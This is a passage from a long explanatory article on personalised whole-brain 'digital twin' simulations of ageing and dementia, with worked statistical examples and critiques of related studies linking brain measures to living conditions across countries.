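P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the measurement's error. Suppose a brain twin predicts a global coupling of 2.0 for this year, with a standard error of 0.2, and a new scan gives 2.4, with a standard error of 0.4. K is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.16), or 0.2, and the new estimate is 2.08. The scan is less certain than the prediction, so the estimate moves only a fifth of the way towards it. After many scans, the twin would contain much more information than any single scan.

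A model fitted to one scan never receives such corrections. If the person has a stroke a week later, the model still describes the brain before the stroke. Even on the day of the scan, researchers can't separate the person's usual state from the effects of a bad night's sleep.

Updating a twin would require both further scans and a model that can predict what the next scan should show. The HDMF's equations cover firing, receptors, blood flow and the adjustment of inhibition, but not ageing or disease, so running a twin for three simulated years would produce three years of the same resting activity. To forecast decline, researchers would need equations for how the parameters change with time, or a statistical model that relates a person's parameters to what later happened to people with similar values.

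According to Trinity College Dublin's release, the next step is prediction over time. A fair test would use people whose data had not been used to develop the forecasting method. Researchers would build each person's twin from a first scan, predict that person's memory or diagnosis some years later, and check whether the predictions were more accurate than ones based on age, education and a memory test. These simple measures already predict decline to some extent, so a twin that did no better would add little for a doctor.

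According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), people sometimes use "digital twin" more loosely, conflating it with whole-brain simulations and with foundation models, which are large AI models that learn general patterns from neural data. The paper uses "sensory digital twin" for a model of an animal's sensory systems, and "embodied digital twin" for a model of the entire animal, including its body and relationship with its surroundings. In these terms, the models in the November study are whole-brain simulations fitted to individuals.

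### Other ways to build a brain twin

Some teams model fewer people in much more detail. *A digital twin approach for simultaneous reconstruction of brain anatomy and dynamics* (Fabbrizzi, Amato and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called FEDE and applies it to one toddler with autism. FEDE reconstructs the child's brain anatomy from medical images and simulates neural activity within it. It uses finite-element analysis, which divides a complicated shape into many small pieces and solves physical equations across them. The researchers adjusted the model's parameters until it reproduced the child's recorded brain activity.

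The fitted model suggested that some of the child's synapses transmit signals abnormally, which the researchers describe as consistent with what is known about autism. The support this gives the model is limited, because they had adjusted the model using the data it reproduced, and several other abnormalities could have been consistent with autism. With only one child, researchers can't test whether the model fits this child better than another. Applying FEDE to even ten children, some without autism, would allow that comparison. The HDMF twins have much less anatomical detail, but there are enough of them for such tests.

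A team at Japan's National Center of Neurology and Psychiatry and Tohoku University built a model fitted to behaviour as well as brain activity, described in *A digital copy of your brain that predicts how you think* (2026). It has two neural networks. The first uses a person's resting functional connectivity to set the parameters of the second, which performs simulated tasks and predicts the person's choices, reaction times and BOLD signals. The twins in the November study simulate only the brain at rest.

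The researchers tested the model on 228 people, some with psychiatric disorders. It predicted more than 90% of choices correctly, and its predicted reaction times had a correlation above 0.85 with the real ones. Its predicted brain activity had a correlation of 0.84 with the results of a standard group-level analysis.

These figures are impressive as predictions, but they don't show how much the model captures about each individual. If a task is easy and most people answer correctly 90% of the time, a model that always gives the right answer will predict 90% of their choices without using any information about the person. Reaction times may also correlate well because everyone is slower on harder tasks. Agreement with a group-level analysis shows only that the model matches an average. The most informative test would be to give the network another person's connectivity and measure how far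 its accuracy falls. A very small drop would mean that the network had learned more about the tasks than about the individuals.

The team also used the model to calculate which changes in connectivity would alter a person's processing speed or emotional response, but didn't try any of them in real brains.

The largest of these efforts, the Stanford Digital Brain Project, has not yet scanned anyone. Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced it on 2 November 2026, three weeks before the twin study appeared. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years. That is around 140 hours per person, compared with a few minutes in the twin study. Private donors are paying for the project, and Stanford hasn't disclosed the amount. Chan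 (2026), in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, reported on 11 November that the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants.

The project will use a 7-tesla MRI scanner to locate brain activity to within about a millimetre, and a wearable helmet to record the brain's magnetic fields to within about a millisecond. Participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. The team will then train a large neural network on both sets of recordings. Unlike the HDMF approach, the project will collect a great deal of data on each of a few people, who will perform tasks instead of resting, and its network will learn its own internal rules instead of starting from equations about neurons.

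The testing planned in the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) is stricter than what is known of the twin study's testing. The project promises to test its model on experimental conditions left out of the training and on data from other laboratories, and to compare it with simpler models. It also promises to share its data and models with researchers worldwide.

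Its most ambitious idea is that a model made to match both kinds of recording, together with behaviour, will show brain activity in finer detail than either recording, rivalling that from electrodes inside the brain. Identifiability is a problem here too, because many different patterns of activity among neurons can add up to the same signal outside the head. The team will also make the two recordings one after the other, so they won't capture the same moment. Researchers could test the idea by comparing the model's detailed predictions with recordings from patients who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

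The Transmitter reports that questions remain about whether the project is feasible and how useful it will be to science. Its *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes neuroscientists as divided more generally over whether foundation models that predict brain responses will help them understand how brains work. Researchers could run experiments on an accurate network far faster than on people, but they would then have to work out why the network responds as it does.

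## What the twins show about ageing and dementia

Averages over thousands of twins can reveal differences between groups, even if the twins are too rough to describe individuals well. Vázquez reports that age was the factor most closely linked to how predictably the simulated neural activity fluctuated. People with mild cognitive impairment, Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal degeneration differed from healthy participants in a combination of activity level, variability and excitation-inhibition balance. Those with frontotemporal degeneration differed most overall.

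Neither Vázquez nor IFISC reports how large these differences were, how many participants had each diagnosis or whether activity became more or less regular with age. The sizes matter because even a very small difference can be statistically significant in a sample this large. With 6,986 people, a correlation of 0.03 with age would be significant at the usual 5% level but account for less than a thousandth of the variation between people.

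### Level, variability and balance

The level of activity is the average firing rate during the simulation. Variability is how much the rate varies around that average, usually measured by the standard deviation. The level should differ little between twins if they all share a target rate.

The excitation-inhibition balance is harder to define. In the isolated region from the worked example, excitatory neurons fire at 3.06 Hz and inhibitory neurons at 3.9 Hz, a ratio of 0.78. Dividing the current from self-excitation (0.034 nA) by the inhibitory current (0.039 nA) instead gives 0.87. After the region has adapted to the simulated drug, the firing rates and their ratio are the same as before, but the inhibitory current has risen to 0.049 nA, which lowers the ratio of currents to 0.69. By that measure the balance has shifted towards inhibition, even though the only disturbance was extra excitation.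 A report that a disease alters the balance is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the formula.

### Measuring regularity

Entropy measures how unpredictable a signal is. Two signals can have the same average and variability but very different entropy. One version, permutation entropy, depends only on the order of neighbouring values. Members of the team had used it on EEG recordings in *Structural inequality and temporal brain dynamics*, where age and cognition were the strongest predictors of brain dynamics after income inequality. The twin study may have used a different version.

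To calculate permutation entropy, take every run of three consecutive values and note whether the order is low-middle-high, low-high-middle or one of the other four possibilities. If p_k is the share of runs with order k, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k.

H is 0 bits if every run has the same order, and log₂ 6 (about 2.58) bits if all six orders are equally common. The two sequences below contain the same eight numbers.

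| | Regular sequence | Irregular sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 1, 3, 5, 7, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 2, 4, 7, 5, 3, 8, 1, 6 |
| Mean | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Permutation entropy | 1.46 bits | 2.58 bits |

The regular sequence has six runs of three. Three rise throughout, two fall throughout, and one (7, 8, 6) rises and then drops below its starting value. The entropy is (1/2)(1) + (1/3)(1.58) + (1/6)(2.58) = 1.46 bits. In the irregular sequence, each of the six orders occurs once, so the entropy is at its maximum.

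Real estimates need hundreds of values and depend on the time between them. If researchers sampled the same slow wave twice as often, more of the runs would rise or fall steadily, and the entropy would drop. The entropy of neural activity simulated in one-millisecond steps therefore cannot be compared with that of a BOLD signal recorded every two seconds.

### Age and sex

A change in coupling alone can change regularity. In the two-region model from the discussion of fitting, activity that the regions share fades at the rate a − c, where c is the coupling. With a = 1, the correlation between the shared activity and its value one time unit later rises from 0.55 to 0.61 when c rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The activity becomes more predictable even though the noise and local inhibition stay the same.

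If each twin has only two or three personal parameters, all the features come from those few numbers and can't vary independently. The age result might then just reflect a link between age and global coupling, or between age and how fast inhibition adapts. Regularity could still be a useful summary because it combines the effects of several parameters, but it would not be a separate discovery about the ageing brain.

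Real BOLD signals offer some support for the result. *Monofractal analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging*, a review, discusses the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 for a signal without memory and higher for a persistent signal, in which high values tend to be followed by more high values. In adults aged 19 to 85, the average exponent across grey matter had a correlation of 0.35 with age. Signals became more persistent with age most clearly in the parietal and frontal lobes, but the exponent fell in parts of the temporal lobe, the limbic lobe and the insula. One proposed cause is the loss of cells that release acetylcholine, since a drug that blocks this chemical also makes the signals more persistent.

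A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the variation, so people of the same age still differ a lot. The team could check the twins by comparing the regularity of each participant's simulated BOLD signal with that of the real one, which it already has. If the fitting used only functional connectivity, which doesn't depend on the order of the images, agreement would be good evidence that the twins capture something real about timing.

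Vázquez also mentions patterns associated with sex, without describing them. Men have more red blood cells per millilitre of blood on average, and therefore more haemoglobin, which affects the BOLD signal directly. Women have smaller brains on average, so each region contains fewer cubes to average over and its signal is noisier. A model with the same blood-flow constants for everyone could turn either difference into a difference in neural parameters, so the sex patterns need some caution.

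### Several small differences at once

The result for frontotemporal degeneration is about how far the disease departs overall from the healthy pattern. A disease can be far from that pattern even if each feature on its own is close to normal.

Suppose that firing level and variability have a correlation ρ of 0.8 among healthy people, so those with higher activity usually have more variable activity too. Let d_1 and d_2 be the differences between the patients' averages and the healthy averages, in standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure that allows for the correlation between features, is

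D² = (d_1² + d_2² − 2ρ d_1 d_2) / (1 − ρ²).

If patients are half a standard deviation higher than healthy people on both activity and variability, D² is (0.25 + 0.25 − 0.4)/0.36, or 0.28, and D is 0.53. This is barely more than the 0.5 for either feature alone, because healthy people with high activity also tend to have high variability. If patients are instead half a standard deviation higher on activity and half a standard deviation lower on variability, D² is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.4)/0.36, or 2.5, and D is 1.58, because few healthy people have that combination.

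If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a random patient would score higher than a random healthy person about 64% of the time on a single feature that differs by 0.5 standard deviations. On the best combination of the two features, the patient would score higher about 87% of the time.

Something similar may explain an odd result described in the review *Network Models of Neurodegeneration* (2025). In one Alzheimer's study, the fitted parameters distinguished patients from healthy people better than fibre connections alone did, and they correlated strongly with cognitive performance. Yet each person's best-fitting values did not differ significantly between the groups. This can happen if the groups differ in the combination of parameters rather than in any single one, or if the parameters track how ill each patient is better than they separate patients from healthy people.

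Distances of this kind also have a bias. Random error can make each difference positive or negative, but squaring makes every error add to the distance. If there is no true difference at all, the expected value of D² between the averages of two groups is roughly

p (1/n_1 + 1/n_2),

where p is the number of features and n_1 and n_2 are the group sizes. Suppose researchers use four features in each of 90 regions, 360 in total, and compare 5,000 healthy people with 1,000 patients. Chance alone would give a D of about 0.7. With only 100 patients, it would give about 1.9.

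Frontotemporal degeneration is much rarer than Alzheimer's disease, so its group in the twin study is probably smaller. If the team used many features and did not correct for group size, the small sample could explain part of this group's larger departure. Researchers can check by shuffling the diagnoses many times, recalculating the distance each time, and subtracting the average from the original distance. With only a few features per person, the problem would be negligible.

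The result is also plausible because frontotemporal degeneration damages some regions severely and leaves others nearly intact. Activity could fall in some regions and rise in others as the network adjusts, in which case a whole-brain average would hide much of the change.

### How the results compare with earlier models

Gatica and colleagues used the standard DMF to study ageing in 161 healthy people from Belgium, aged 10 to 80. They divided participants into four age groups and built one model per group, using 20 brain regions and the group's average fibre table. They ran each model 112 times at each value of G from 1 to 3, in steps of 0.1.

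They were interested in how groups of three or more regions share information, which a table of correlations can miss. Their measure, O-information, is

Ω = [Σ H(X_i) − H(X)] − [H(X) − Σ H(X_i | all the others)].

H(X_i) is the entropy of one region's activity, H(X) is the entropy of all the regions together, and the last term is the sum of each region's remaining uncertainty once the others are known. If three regions are always all high or all low, with equal probability, each has an entropy of 1 bit and so does the whole group. Ω is then (3 − 1) − (1 − 0) = 1. A positive value means redundancy, in which regions carry copies of the same information.

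Now suppose that two regions vary independently and the third is high only when the first two differ. The group's entropy is 2 bits, so Ω is (3 − 2) − (2 − 0) = −1. A negative value means synergy. Any two of the regions together determine the third, although no two are correlated.

An earlier analysis of real scans had found more redundancy in people aged 60 to 80 than in younger people. The models reproduced this for groups of every size from 3 to 20 regions, although Gatica and colleagues had fitted them only to pairs of regions. The effect was modest. The reported test statistics imply that a random run of the oldest group's model had more redundancy than a random run of a younger group's model about 60 to 62% of the time. The statistical significance is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the test compared simulation runs instead of people. More runs would make the p-value smaller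 without adding evidence about new participants.

The researchers then tested whether changes in fibres could produce the effect. They fitted a curve relating each link's average strength in the youngest group to its strength in the oldest, and used it to "age" the fibre tables of the 28 youngest participants. Simulations using these aged tables and the oldest group's G of 2.8 had more redundancy than simulations of the young. Redundancy did not increase significantly when they used a straight line instead of the curve, so the uneven loss of links seems to matter. The links that weakened most clearly with age formed two main clusters, one around the striatum, hippocampus and nearby structures and the other around the cerebellum.

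Both this study and the twin study connect age with predictability, but they measure different things. Redundancy is how well one region's activity predicts another's at the same moment, whereas regularity is how well a region's past predicts its future. The twins may also be unable to reproduce the changes that Gatica and colleagues found. If they share one fibre table, it can't show uneven fibre loss, and if they use the same 90-region atlas as the team's earlier models, they don't include the cerebellum. On the other hand, the 2022 models failed to reproduce a core of especially redundant regions seen in older people, and the researchers suggest that fitting a model to each person, as the twin study does, might help.

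The team's most relevant earlier work on dementia is *Diversity-sensitive brain clocks linked to biophysical mechanisms in aging and dementia* (Coronel-Oliveros, Moguilner and colleagues, 2025). The study used EEG recordings from 1,399 people, including healthy participants from richer and poorer parts of the world and patients with Alzheimer's disease or the behavioural form of frontotemporal degeneration. The researchers estimated connectivity inside the brain from these scalp recordings and used it to predict each person's age. They then used a whole-brain model to look for mechanisms behind the brain age gap, which is the predicted age minus the actual age.

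In the EEG study, larger brain age gaps were associated with overexcitability and a loss of structural connections in healthy ageing, while dementia was associated with underexcitability and a more severe loss of connections. The twin study also found that patients differ in the excitation-inhibition balance, but it does not report the direction, so it cannot confirm or contradict the shift to underexcitability. Gaps in the EEG study were larger in patients, especially women with Alzheimer's disease, whereas frontotemporal degeneration stood out among the twins. These findings are compatible because a brain age gap measures only changes that resemble ageing. A disease that alters the brain in other ways could produce a small gap but a large overall departure from normal.

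Even the team's own results conflict on the direction of the imbalance. *From Biophysical Mechanisms of Brain Clocks to Biobehavioral Age Gaps* (Ibáñez, 2025) summarises the EEG study alongside a model based on MRI scans of 1,084 healthy adults. In the MRI study, people whose brains seemed old for their age had weaker coupling between regions and more inhibition. More inhibition would normally make neurons less excitable, the opposite of the EEG result for ageing.

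For dementia, the conflict is reversed. Moguilner and colleagues found a loss of inhibition in patients' functional MRI and linked it to gender and disease duration, while the EEG study suggests underexcitability. Background evidence favours excess excitation at some stage. *Subject-specific features of excitation/inhibition profiles in neurodegenerative diseases* reports that researchers think overexcitation plays a pivotal role in how Alzheimer's disease and frontotemporal degeneration develop.

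Disease stage could explain some of the disagreement. If neurons are overexcitable before symptoms and underexcitable later, as the team has suggested, then twins of people with mild cognitive impairment might be shifted towards excitation and twins of people with advanced Alzheimer's disease towards inhibition. The twin study includes both groups, so its data could be used to test this. Stage can't explain the conflict over healthy ageing, which is more likely due to the choice of model and recording. Coronel-Oliveros and colleagues describe their 2026 model as building on a Jansen–Rit model previously used in dementia, and "excitability" in such a model isn't necessarily the same as weak inhibition in the DMF.

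Simulations of smaller circuits show that it is hard to infer a cause from one measurement. *Linking Age Changes in Human Cortical Microcircuits to Impaired Brain Function* simulated three changes that come with age and calculated the EEG each would produce.

| Simulated change | Overall power | Decline of power with frequency | Frequency of the main rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of inhibitory cells | Lower | Flatter | Lower |
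| Loss of NMDA receptor function | Lower | No significant change | Lower |
| Loss of dendritic spines, where neurons receive input | Lower | Flatter | No significant change |

Each of the three measurements responds to at least two of the changes, so the cause can be identified only from all three together, which works because each row is different. This is a good reason for the twin study to use several features. However, these EEG measurements depend on rhythms of many cycles per second, which the BOLD signal does not retain.

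### Age, illness and the BOLD signal

The twin study compares people of different ages instead of following the same people as they grow older. An 80-year-old scanned in 2020 grew up in the 1940s and 1950s, and a 30-year-old in the 1990s and 2000s, with different schooling, diets and childhood infections. Among people scanned in the same year, age determines year of birth, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effects of ageing from those of generation. The oldest participants are also unusual, because many people die or become too frail to be scanned before 90. This probably makes ageing look milder than it is.

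Blood vessels are a more direct problem. *Evidence of Age-Related Hemodynamic and Functional Connectivity Impairment* examined the timing of the BOLD signal in 64 healthy adults aged 23 to 79. With age, the signal came relatively earlier in the upper frontal cortex and the thalamus, and later in the lower occipital cortex at the back of the brain. Connectivity also fell in frontal and temporal regions.

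A shift in timing alone can lower the correlation between two signals. If both have 20-second cycles, a relative delay of δ seconds multiplies their correlation by cos(2πδ/20). A one-second delay lowers a correlation of 0.5 to 0.48, and a two-second delay lowers it to 0.40.

Researchers can avoid mistaking such shifts for weaker coupling by estimating blood flow and neural interactions together. *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Brain Network Connectivity Maintains Cognition across the Lifespan* took this approach in healthy adults. It found that age affected both the link between neural activity and blood flow and the inhibition that each region exerts on itself, which tended to act over longer times in older people. This is encouraging for the twin study because it suggests that some of the neural change remains after allowing for blood vessels, but it also shows that the vascular part is too large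 to ignore.

Brain shrinkage weakens correlations in another way. If the neural signals of two regions have a correlation of 0.6 and the scanner adds independent noise with half the variance of the neural signal, the measured correlation is 0.6/1.5, or 0.40. If fluid then replaces tissue in a fifth of each region, the neural part of the average signal falls to 80% and its variance to 64%. With the same noise, the measured correlation drops to 0.6 × 0.64/1.14, or 0.34, even though the remaining neurons behave as before. Frontotemporal degeneration causes severe local shrinkage, so this effect could contribute to its large departure from the healthy pattern, as could head movement.

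According to Vázquez, the researchers took account of age, sex, diagnosis and country, as well as scanner and data quality. Adjusting for age, for example, keeps patients from differing from healthy people just because they are older. Adjusting for the scanner helps if each scanner recorded both patients and healthy people. If one clinic supplied most of the patients with frontotemporal degeneration and few healthy participants, it would be hard to separate the effects of the disease from those of the scanner.

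Blood-vessel health and brain shrinkage are not on that list. Age can partly stand in for them when researchers compare diagnoses, but patients may have stiffer vessels and certainly have more shrinkage than healthy people of the same age. Age can't stand in for them at all when researchers are studying the effects of age itself. Recording EEG from some of the same participants would help, since electrical activity does not depend on blood flow. If the twins with the most regular simulated activity belonged to people with unusually regular EEG, stiff blood vessels would be a much less likely explanation.

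## Links between brain activity and living conditions

In the twin study, the team also compared features of the fitted models with conditions where the participants live and found associations in seven of ten environmental domains. According to Trinity College Dublin's release on the twins, the strongest were with democratic conditions, soil and water quality, and air pollution. 张 calls the political indicator "free choice", which may refer to elections. In a second analysis, the team used data about individual participants and found links with healthcare access, childhood experiences and finances.

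张 and Vázquez both report that the main results held after the adjustments described earlier, including those for country and scanner. Neither gives the size or direction of any association, so it is unclear whether, for example, people in more polluted places had more regular or less regular simulated activity.

The release calls these links associations, and 张 uses the equivalent Chinese word. Other news reports make stronger claims. Vázquez describes pollution as an influential factor in brain activity. Cooperativa.cl's *Estudio chileno creó 7.000 cerebros digitales "gemelos" para investigar la mente humana* (2026) says in a subheading that the team confirmed the impact of pollution, healthcare access, childhood and finances.

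Saying that pollution has an impact on brain activity means that it causes a change, so a participant's brain activity would have been different in cleaner air. An association means only that two things vary together, which can also happen because something else affects both, because illness changes people's circumstances, or by chance. The digital twin study compared different people and changed nobody's environment, so the release is right to describe an association.

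### The brain age gap

Much of the earlier research on living conditions and the brain uses the brain age gap, a person's predicted age minus their actual age. Mahdipour, Maleki Balajoo and colleagues (2026), in *Exposome-wide patterns predict brain health in aging*, calculated it for participants in UK Biobank, a research database on about half a million British adults. They started with scans of 5,025 healthy people, measured the volume of grey matter in 1,054 regions, and fitted the formula

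predicted age = b_0 + b_1 v_1 + b_2 v_2 + … + b_1054 v_1054,

where v_k is the volume of region k and b_k is its weight. With so many weights, a formula can match people's ages by exploiting quirks of their particular scans. The researchers therefore used ridge regression, a method that penalises large weights.

The researchers then applied the formula to 34,365 other people. Predicted and actual ages correlated at 0.76, and the average error was 3.93 years. A 70-year-old whose scan looks like that of a typical 74-year-old has a gap of +4 years. In this sample, 90% of people had gaps between about −9 and +10 years.

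Age predictions of this kind are pulled towards the average age, which was about 64 here. In an ordinary regression with a correlation of 0.76, predicted age rises by only 0.58 years (0.76²) for each year of actual age. A typical 80-year-old would therefore get a predicted age of about 73 (64 + 0.58 × 16), which is a gap of −7 years between predicted and actual age, and a typical 50-year-old would get about 56, a gap of +6. Unless researchers correct for this, a country whose participants average 55 will seem to have brains about six years older for their age than a country whose participants average 70.

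A positive gap also does not necessarily mean fast ageing. Someone born with slightly less grey matter than average could have a gap of +4 at both 40 and 70 while ageing at a normal rate. Mahdipour and colleagues raise this problem and question the assumption that all healthy brains follow a single path. They use the gap as an indicator of grey matter health and avoid calling it brain ageing.

The digital twin study relates living conditions to features of simulated brain activity, not to the brain age gap. Research on the brain age gap can support a general link between living conditions and the brain, but it can't confirm a link with excitation, inhibition or the regularity of firing.

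### Studies that compare countries

The twin study's closest predecessor also came from a team led by Ibáñez. In *The exposome of brain aging across 34 countries*, Moguilner, Migeot and colleagues (2026) related the brain age gaps of 18,701 people to 73 country-level indicators. The participants were healthy or had one of the diagnoses included in the twin study. According to BarcelonaBeta Brain Research Centre's *How the environment influences biological brain ageing* (2026), the indicators covered pollution, extreme temperatures, lack of green space, poverty, inequality and limited civic participation.

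Physical conditions were mainly associated with older-looking brain structure, and social conditions more with older-looking brain function. People with a heavy overall burden of exposures had 3.3 to 9.1 times the risk of accelerated brain ageing, a larger difference than the researchers found for the diagnoses. Together, the indicators explained up to 15.5 times as much of the variation in brain age as single indicators did.

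That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because with 34 countries, 33 unrelated indicators are enough to reproduce any set of national averages exactly, whatever the indicators measure, and this study had 73. A model that combines them can come close to giving each country its own average, while a model with a single indicator can only fit a line or simple curve to the averages. Any difference between countries' scans, including one caused by equipment or recruitment, will then seem to be an effect of the exposome.

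The researchers compared their models using the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of parameters and L is how probable the data are under the fitted model. A lower value is better, and each extra parameter costs two points. The combined models improved on the single-indicator ones by 2,034 to 3,127 points, so even a hundred extra parameters would have cost little by comparison. But if L treats 18,701 people as independent pieces of evidence, the criterion greatly overstates how much 34 countries can reveal. In an ordinary regression on the whole sample, improvements of this size would mean that the combined model reduced the unexplained variation by between a tenth and a sixth.

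The researchers also tested their models on people left out of the fitting, which guards against models that have memorised individuals. Checking whether a model has memorised national averages would require testing it on people from countries left out of the fitting entirely.

*Why dementia prevention falls short when we ignore the exposome*, a Springer Nature Communities post by members of the team, describes the effects as synergistic, meaning that exposures do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. This is plausible, but 73 indicators form 2,628 pairs, and 34 countries are far too few to show which pairs interact.

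A year earlier, Santamaría-García, Moguilner and colleagues (2025), in *The exposome of healthy and accelerated aging across 40 countries*, had studied 161,981 people with an average age of 67. They predicted age from surveys instead of brain scans and called the difference between predicted and actual age the biobehavioural age gap. According to Ibanez (2025), in *Biobehavioral Age Gaps as a Global Index to Assess Disparities*, the prediction used protective factors (preserved cognition, functional ability and education) and risk factors (heart and metabolic conditions, sensory impairments and being female).

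Europeans had the healthiest results, and people in Egypt and South Africa had the largest gaps. For the comparison of poorer with richer countries, the researchers report a Cliff's delta of 0.48 to 0.56. This measure is

δ = P(A > B) − P(A < B),

where A is the gap of a random person from one group and B that of a random person from the other. A delta of 0.48 means that the person from the poorer country would have the larger gap about 74% of the time. Larger gaps also went with poorer air, more inequality between the sexes, less party freedom and weaker elections, which overlaps with the strongest results for the twins.

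This study followed some participants over time, and a larger gap predicted later decline in both everyday functioning (a correlation of −0.33) and cognition (−0.22), so the measure captures something relevant to health. But some of the difference between countries comes from the factors used to calculate the gap, which include education. In countries where fewer children went to school in the 1950s and 1960s, people now in their sixties and seventies have less education, which directly enlarges their gaps. An association between the gap and social conditions is therefore partly circular, because the gap is calculated partly from those conditions.

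Carmen Rodríguez-Blázquez, an epidemiologist, commented on the work in Science Media Centre Spain's *A global study shows that physical, social and political factors influence ageing* (2025). She praised its quality but said there is no consensus on how to measure such gaps. She pointed out that the surveys left out healthcare access and social support, and that poorer countries generally have lower-quality data. The second analysis of the digital twins does include healthcare access.

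Publicity for both studies made causal claims in its titles, whereas the November release on the twins more carefully described "associations". Trinity College Dublin titled its pieces *Political instability, environmental conditions, and social inequality accelerate aging* (2025) and *Researchers show physical and social environmental exposures shape biological brain age worldwide*. The second covers the 34-country study, whose abstract also concludes that the exposome accelerates brain ageing.

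### Studies of individuals in one country

Mahdipour and colleagues tried to predict people's brain age gaps from 261 variables describing their lives and health. In 3,706 people, the predicted and actual gaps had a correlation of 0.23, so the variables accounted for about 5% of the variation in the gaps. The result was almost the same when they used two fewer variables in an overlapping sample of 4,292 people. Two other algorithms did slightly worse, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.17.

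Blood pressure, smoking, alcohol, diabetes and diet contributed most to the predictions, along with bone density and hip circumference. How long an exposure lasted and when in life it occurred mattered more than whether it was present. For instance, the duration of smoking was among the top 30 variables, while current smoking status ranked 207th. This could be a problem for studies like that of the digital brain twins, because an indicator of this year's air quality may poorly reflect the air a 75-year-old has breathed since childhood.

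Childhood adversity contributed little in the British data, although the digital twin study found a link with childhood experiences. The British study measured grey matter volume, while the digital twin study simulated brain activity. The digital twin study's participants also came from 16 countries and probably had a wider range of childhoods.

The same reasoning could explain why exposures account for only 5% of the variation in Britain but seem to matter much more in the 34-country study. British residents share one political system and one national health service, so British data can't show what these contribute. But UK Biobank also scanned everyone on the same model of scanner with the same settings, so equipment differences contribute almost nothing to the 5%, unlike in a comparison between countries.

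A team at Harvard examined dementia itself instead of brain scans. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposome‐wide association study and predictive risk score for incident Alzheimer's disease*, followed 499,992 UK Biobank participants who did not have dementia at the start. Over a median of 15.3 years, 8,881 of them developed it. The researchers tested 193 exposures one at a time using the Cox model,

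h(t) = h_0(t) exp(βx + other terms),

where h(t) is the rate at which people develop dementia at time t, x is the exposure, and the other terms adjust for age, sex, ethnicity, overall health, assessment centre and the main genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. The hazard ratio, exp(β), is how many times higher the rate becomes when x increases by one unit.

With 193 tests at the usual 5% level, about ten would pass by chance alone, so the researchers divided 0.05 by 193 and counted only results with a p-value below 0.00026. Even so, 76 exposures passed, 45 of them associated with more dementia and 31 with less.

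| Exposure | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Never eating eggs | 1.76 |
| Unemployment | 1.72 |
| Renting a home instead of owning it | 1.64 |
| Financial difficulties | 1.39 |
| Smoking, per step up in frequency | 1.18 |
| Nitrogen dioxide in the air, per 9.7 micrograms per cubic metre | 1.08 |
| Computer use, per 1.4 hours a day | 0.86 |
| More vehicles in the household | 0.80 |

Owning a second car surely doesn't protect the brain, and avoiding eggs is probably not more harmful than unemployment. The strict threshold makes chance findings less likely, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. The researchers did not adjust each exposure for income, so car ownership, renting and perhaps air pollution may partly reflect income.

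Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Environmental Exposures Associated With Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias* (2026) says that an exposure associated with dementia doesn't necessarily cause it. It gives the example of people who take several medicines, who have a higher risk of dementia, probably because they have more health problems and not because of the drugs.

Still, the British results on finances and air pollution agree with those of the digital twin study. The British participants all live under the same government, so differences between countries can't explain their results.

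### Sixteen countries, sixteen values

The release on the twins does not state at what geographic level the team measured its environmental indicators. The team probably used one value per country for democratic conditions. For air pollution, it could have used a national average, a city figure or an estimate for each person's address. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on which of these it used.

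If an indicator takes one value per country, 16 countries supply only 16 values. To test a correlation r between n pairs of values, researchers calculate

t = r √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²).

With 16 countries, t must reach 2.14 to be significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.50 between the indicator and the countries' average brain features. With 6,986 independent people, a correlation of 0.023 would be enough.

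With only 16 countries, a single outlier can also change the correlation substantially. If 15 countries show no correlation and the sixteenth lies four standard deviations above their average on both the indicator and the brain feature, adding the sixteenth raises the correlation from 0 to 0.50. The team could check for this by repeating the analysis 16 times, leaving out a different country each time.

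Researchers can analyse individuals instead of national averages, but this adds less information than the number of people suggests. Participants from one country resemble one another because they share schools, food, hospitals and often a scanner. Let ρ be the correlation between two people from the same country, which is also the share of the variation that lies between countries. With m people in each country, the sample carries as much information about a national indicator as

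n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent people. The twin study averages 437 people per country. If ρ is 0.05, an assumed value, the denominator is 1 + 436 × 0.05, or about 22.8, and 6,986 people carry the information of about 307.

This agrees with the calculation for 16 values. If 5% of the variation lies between countries, a correlation of 0.50 across national averages corresponds to one of about 0.11 across individuals. That is also roughly the smallest correlation that would be significant at the 5% level in a sample of 307 independent people.

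| Study | People | Countries | Equivalent independent people if ρ = 0.05 | Correlation needed across countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin study | 6,986 | 16 | 307 | 0.50 |
| 34-country study | 18,701 | 34 | 657 | 0.34 |
| 40-country study | 161,981 | 40 | 796 | 0.31 |

The 40-country study has 23 times as many people as the twin study but only 2.6 times as much information about a national indicator. Scanning more people in the same countries adds little, because the effective sample size approaches a limit, the number of countries divided by ρ (the correlation between people from the same country). A million participants from 16 countries would therefore provide only as much information as about 320 independent participants.

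Ignoring this problem produces false findings. An analysis that treated the 6,986 people as independent would underestimate the uncertainty by a factor of √22.8, or about 4.8. A national indicator with no relation to the brain would then appear significant at the 5% level about 68% of the time, so ten such indicators would yield about seven false associations. The twin study also found seven out of ten, but this match is a coincidence that depends on the assumed ρ, and the team did account for country in some way. Nobody can judge whether seven out of ten is more than chance would produce without knowing how the team did so.

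*The rush of aging on the winds of change*, a Springer Nature Communities post about the 40-country study, describes linear regressions on all 161,981 individuals. An analysis of that many people will almost always produce tiny p-values unless it accounts for the similarity of people from the same country, so the sizes of the differences are a better guide to the study's findings than its p-values.

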